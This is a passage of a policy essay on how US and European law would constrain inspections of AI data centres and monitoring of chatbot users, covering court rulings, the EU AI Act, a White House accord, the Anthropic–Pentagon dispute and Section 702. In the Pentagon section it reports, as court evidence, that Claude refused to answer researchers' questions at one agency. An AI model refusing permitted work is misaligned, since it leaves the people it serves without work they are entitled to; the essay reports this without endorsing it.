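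Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find a two-part test in the decision. The third-party doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the person did not share them for the company's own use. Records of chip-hours fail the first part because they reveal little about anyone. Chatbot conversations easily pass it, but the second part is less certain because a user does want the company's computer to process his question. He could argue that he wanted a reply and never invited staff to read the conversation. If a court agreed, the inspector would need a warrant for the conversations that specified what she was looking for. A demand for every customer's conversations would raise the question *Chatrie* left open, whether one warrant can cover many people whom nobody suspects.

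The operator has rights of its own. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the inspector doesn't have to suspect the business of a violation as long as she chose it under a neutral plan, such as a random draw from a register.

Closely regulated businesses, whose owners know from the start that inspectors will call, are an exception to the warrant requirement. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, allows inspections without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, needs to inspect without one, and acts under a law that limits when, where and what inspectors may search. Data centres would probably not qualify today. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries (alcohol, firearms, mining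 and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to the public. A legislature could argue that large training runs do pose such a risk, and pass a detailed licensing law. That argument would be much stronger for a registered AI cluster than for a data centre that hosts shops' websites and hospital records.

The inspector could do the job without the exception. Under *Patel*, a hotel must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker, but police who fear tampering can guard the guest register in the meantime. A cluster of 10,000 H100s takes about 12 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so a two-day hearing would leave time to intervene. A cluster of 100,000 would take only 28 hours, so the law would have to let the inspector suspend the run while the judge decided.

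Congress chose a similar compromise for chemical weapons. Under a 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials ask a plant's owner for consent before international inspectors enter. If the owner refuses a routine visit, the officials need an administrative warrant and have to tell the judge how the inspectors chose the plant. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors visit registered clusters on a neutral schedule but require evidence before they enter an undeclared building. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The United States could use the same clause in an AI treaty to hide a military project, and China would presumably want that clause too.

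### The European tests

European courts ask whether a measure is proportionate. It must be suitable for its aim and necessary (no milder measure would work as well), and its harm must not be excessive compared with its benefit. An inspector's demand for chip-hours would probably pass, but a demand for all customers' conversations would probably be judged unnecessary, because the inspector could start with the chip-hours and ask about only the customers whose use looked suspicious.

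The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test strictly to data about whole populations. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed governments to order such general retention only for a limited time, under independent review, and against a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A government could more easily show such a threat after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in than from a forecast. It would struggle to justify retention throughout a decades-long halt.

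The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind the United Kingdom, is more tolerant of interception. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if safeguards apply at every stage, starting with approval by an independent body. The British system failed this test partly because a government minister had approved the warrants.

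European law gives companies less protection before a search than American law does. In 2011 EU competition inspectors searched offices of the railway company Deutsche Bahn without a court's permission, and the company challenged the searches in court. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the chance to challenge a search afterwards was enough protection. But it annulled two of the three inspections because officials had briefed the inspectors before the first search about a separate complaint outside that search's stated purpose.

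| What the inspector wants | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and hours | The operator can insist on a warrant or a hearing | The operator can challenge the demand in court, possibly only afterwards |
| Customers' names and bills | The operator can object, but the customers probably cannot | Customers have data protection rights, and the demand must be necessary |
| What customers typed | Probably needs a warrant that describes what she is looking for | Access to suspects' data may pass, but collecting everyone's probably would not |

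### What governments have chosen for AI

Legislators have so far done much less than these tests would allow. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a power of inspection. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about such a model and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the Commission's findings and then go to court. These provisions give access to models but not to buildings, so they would do little to reveal a training run that nobody declared.

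California and New York make developers of the most advanced models publish their policies on catastrophic risk, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*. Illinois has added an audit requirement. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, which outsiders can't learn from the published policy alone.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the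 auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, when they also aim to hold the first board review. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there were any standards to audit against. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair when the audited company pays the auditor.

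In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can see unfinished models and talk to worried engineers, both of which an annual audit may miss. But the company can end her access if it dislikes what she finds, unless a contract or a law protects her.

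| Arrangement | Who is watched | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models | The company, before the Commission and in court |
| Illinois' audit law | AI developers covered by the law | The developer, in court |
| White House accord | Six companies, by themselves and an auditor they hire | Any signatory can simply stop taking part |
| Embedded evaluators | Laboratories that have invited them | The laboratory, which sets the terms |

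Ordinary consumer law may prove more forceful than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which it could do without a new AI law. Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

### Watching the users

None of these arrangements is aimed at the people who use AI, but AI companies already monitor them. De Mello Barreto explains that providers may scan conversations for signs of misuse, flag high-risk users and ban accounts. American privacy law restricts the reading of customers' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business and protecting the provider's property. A company may also tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. When de Mello Barreto was writing, in March 2025, AI companies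 had no clear obligation to report such danger.

A mass shooting made this discretion controversial. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's account the previous June over violent content. The company had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the account did not meet its threshold for a referral.

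A lower threshold for reporting users would apply to everyone, even if hindsight makes it look obviously right. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence, and software flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The company would then report 450 dangerous people and 50,000 harmless ones, such as novelists and people with dark thoughts they will never act on. Armed police might visit them. Some people who most need to talk would stop doing so, and a few might move to a model on their own computer, where no company would see their conversations.

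A legislature that wants more reports from companies has to decide whether to require them to search. American law on child sexual abuse material requires internet companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Appeals courts have upheld this because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, and a company that is free not to search is acting for itself when it does. If a law required AI companies to scan every conversation, a court might treat them as agents of the state and apply the Fourth Amendment to the scanning. But de Mello Barreto points out that requiring companies only to report may discourage them from searching at all.

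He considers a third model, based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records. AI companies might similarly keep records of specific high-risk requests, such as help with building a biological weapon. Conversations expose far more than payments do, so he thinks courts might want stronger safeguards. His suggestions include scanning only for a few predefined dangers, deleting records after a fixed period, forbidding police to use them for lesser crimes, and letting users sue. *Chatrie*, which came later, makes it more likely that courts would insist on safeguards like these.

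### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a military contract in 2026 raised the question of who decides how the government may use AI to watch its own citizens. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

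The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei replied that the law permits more surveillance than that implies. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

He was right about the purchases. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) confirms that agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers, and quotes a campaigner who compares this to a police officer paying a landlord to let him into a tenant's flat. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled Google to hand over, so it doesn't directly settle whether buying the same data counts as a search. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end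 such purchases, but the Senate never did.

An agency enforcing limits on AI research could also use this gap. It could buy location data for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and see, without asking a judge, who visited a rival laboratory, a journalist or a clinic. The shortage of analysts used to make this impractical for large groups, but it no longer does.

The Pentagon's better argument is that a government, unlike a company, answers to voters, and that an army cannot depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted much of this by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable. The government had shown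 that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they wrote that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

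Anthropic had won a parallel case in California in August, when a judge ruling under a different statute found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute that conclusion, because the statute before it did not require a bad motive.

In October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no developer can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying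 the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. No decision had been reported by early December, so the September ruling stands.

The Pentagon has the right to choose suppliers that will do what it needs. Blacklisting a company goes further than buying elsewhere, because it also affects what contractors may use. Neither court had to decide whether the government may run AI over purchased data about the whole population. A clause in one company's contract restrains that practice only until another supplier agrees to do the work. Only Congress or the Supreme Court could impose a limit that binds every agency and company.

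### How much liberty people would give up

Elected politicians will pay attention to what voters accept, and the best evidence of that comes from the pandemic. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2020), Marcella Alsan and co-authors surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries. Many were willing to give up some rights for better public health. Willingness was higher among people more exposed to the disease and lower among poorer people. It also changed when the researchers gave people new information, and it declined as the pandemic went on before levelling off. Most people apparently value civil liberties but don't treat them as absolute.

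Opinion on the NSA's surveillance changed in a similar way. The Pew Research Center found in July 2013, soon after the Snowden leaks, that 50 per cent of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data and 44 per cent disapproved. By January 2014 only 40 per cent approved and 53 per cent disapproved.

Polls on AI show strong support for regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred speed. But the question was about a burden on companies, so the answers don't show whether people would let an inspector read their own conversations. Votes suggest some resistance to being watched. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 cities across the United States voted to remove Flock cameras, which read licence plates, or to require public approval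 before installing them.

The pandemic is an imperfect guide to public support for intrusive powers, because people could see hospitals filling up. A catastrophe from runaway AI might give no visible warning. Support would then be weakest before the disaster, when there was still time to design the powers carefully, and strongest just after it.

### Do safeguards hold?

A law can limit a new power with an expiry date, independent judges, records of every search, and rules on how the results may be used. The United States has tried all of these with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same database, and the FBI can search it for a particular American without a judge's approval.

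Section 702 expired in June 2026. Locke Step reports in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Most of the opposition came from Democrats who objected to the president's choice of acting intelligence chief, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants for searches about Americans. The expiry date therefore gave Congress bargaining power, though members used it partly to contest the appointment.

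Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until that approval ends, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. Intelligence chief Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Letting collection continue for nine months after a lapse may be sensible for an intelligence service, but a legislature that wants an AI inspectorate to stop on a certain day has to say so explicitly.

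Supporters want to renew the surveillance law before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees agree, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms. Reformers have long demanded a warrant requirement, among other changes. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, so that members would have to accept or reject both together. *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reports that disputes over the Iran war and military spending had put the defence bill in doubt in early December. The surveillance law's expiry date forces Congress to vote on renewal, but attaching the renewal to a bill that Congress feels it must pass can avoid much of the debate.

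The special court has uncovered abuse, but only after it had happened on a huge scale. In 2022 it counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for information on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Locke Step argues that requiring a warrant for each search would help even if judges rarely refused one, because officials would have to swear to their reasons and someone could later check whether they had lied.

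Logs help only if they are complete. The FBI says over 99 per cent of its searches now follow the rules. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which takes the critics' side, cites reports that the court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to search for information about Americans without logging these uses as searches. Suppose an agency logs 10,000 searches, of which 50 break the rules, and fails to log another 5,000, all of which break the rules. It can truthfully report that 99.5 per cent of its logged searches were proper, although the real figure for all searches is about 66 per cent. For AI inspections, the computer that holds the data should therefore write the log automatically, and a body outside the agency should keep a copy.

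That body's members must also be hard to remove. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the NSA's telephone programme, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

Rules about purpose are the easiest of these safeguards to write and perhaps the easiest to evade. The Deutsche Bahn case shows that a court can enforce such a rule when a company with good lawyers learns what the inspectors knew. An ordinary person whose messages an agency searched in secret will seldom find out, and so will seldom be able to challenge the search in court.

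### Preparing before the emergency

Winter and Bullock propose a policy they call radical optionality. Democracies would avoid strict AI regulation for now, but hire experts, gather information and create flexible legal authorities so that officials can act competently if AI becomes dangerous. Recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure testing take years, and a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will either do too little or regulate clumsily in a panic.

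They would spend almost without limit on this. They argue that even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, a 5 per cent chance of improving humanity's most important invention justifies the spending many times over. The only downside they count is harm to innovation. They leave out the chance that a later government will misuse the legal powers, which also grows as those powers become more flexible. That risk is small for a staff of experts who can test models and much larger for an unused legal power to seize computing clusters.

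In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that officials will take control of advanced AI step by step, each time in response to a real danger. Companies can only promise that a theft or misuse is unlikely, and frightened politicians will want certainty. He thinks the process has begun. A presidential order gave the NSA a central part in deciding which models concern national security, and companies have delayed releases at the administration's request, although no law required them to. He also warns that once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies will argue that only they are competent to judge it. AI could then make the arrangement permanent, because a government that controls the best models and the chips can use them to monitor everyone else's.

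Leicht doubts that anyone can stop this, so he looks for ways to spread the power. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, whistleblowers to have protection, and independent evaluators to become so good that the government has no excuse for moving the work to the NSA. He also wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon. He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of September 2001, as an example of what legislators produce when they wait for an emergency.

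Both plans would put expertise in place before a crisis, but they differ over where. Winter and Bullock mainly want to strengthen the state, while Leicht would put some of the authority outside the federal government. The evaluators in his plan have their own weakness, because they depend on companies for access and often for money. A law could guarantee both access and funding, and could let a civilian agency test models without letting it read customers' conversations.

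The new US Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and a government AI task force is due to report on the technology's risks about a month later. Unless the old Congress acts first, the new one will have until 17 March to decide what happens to Section 702.
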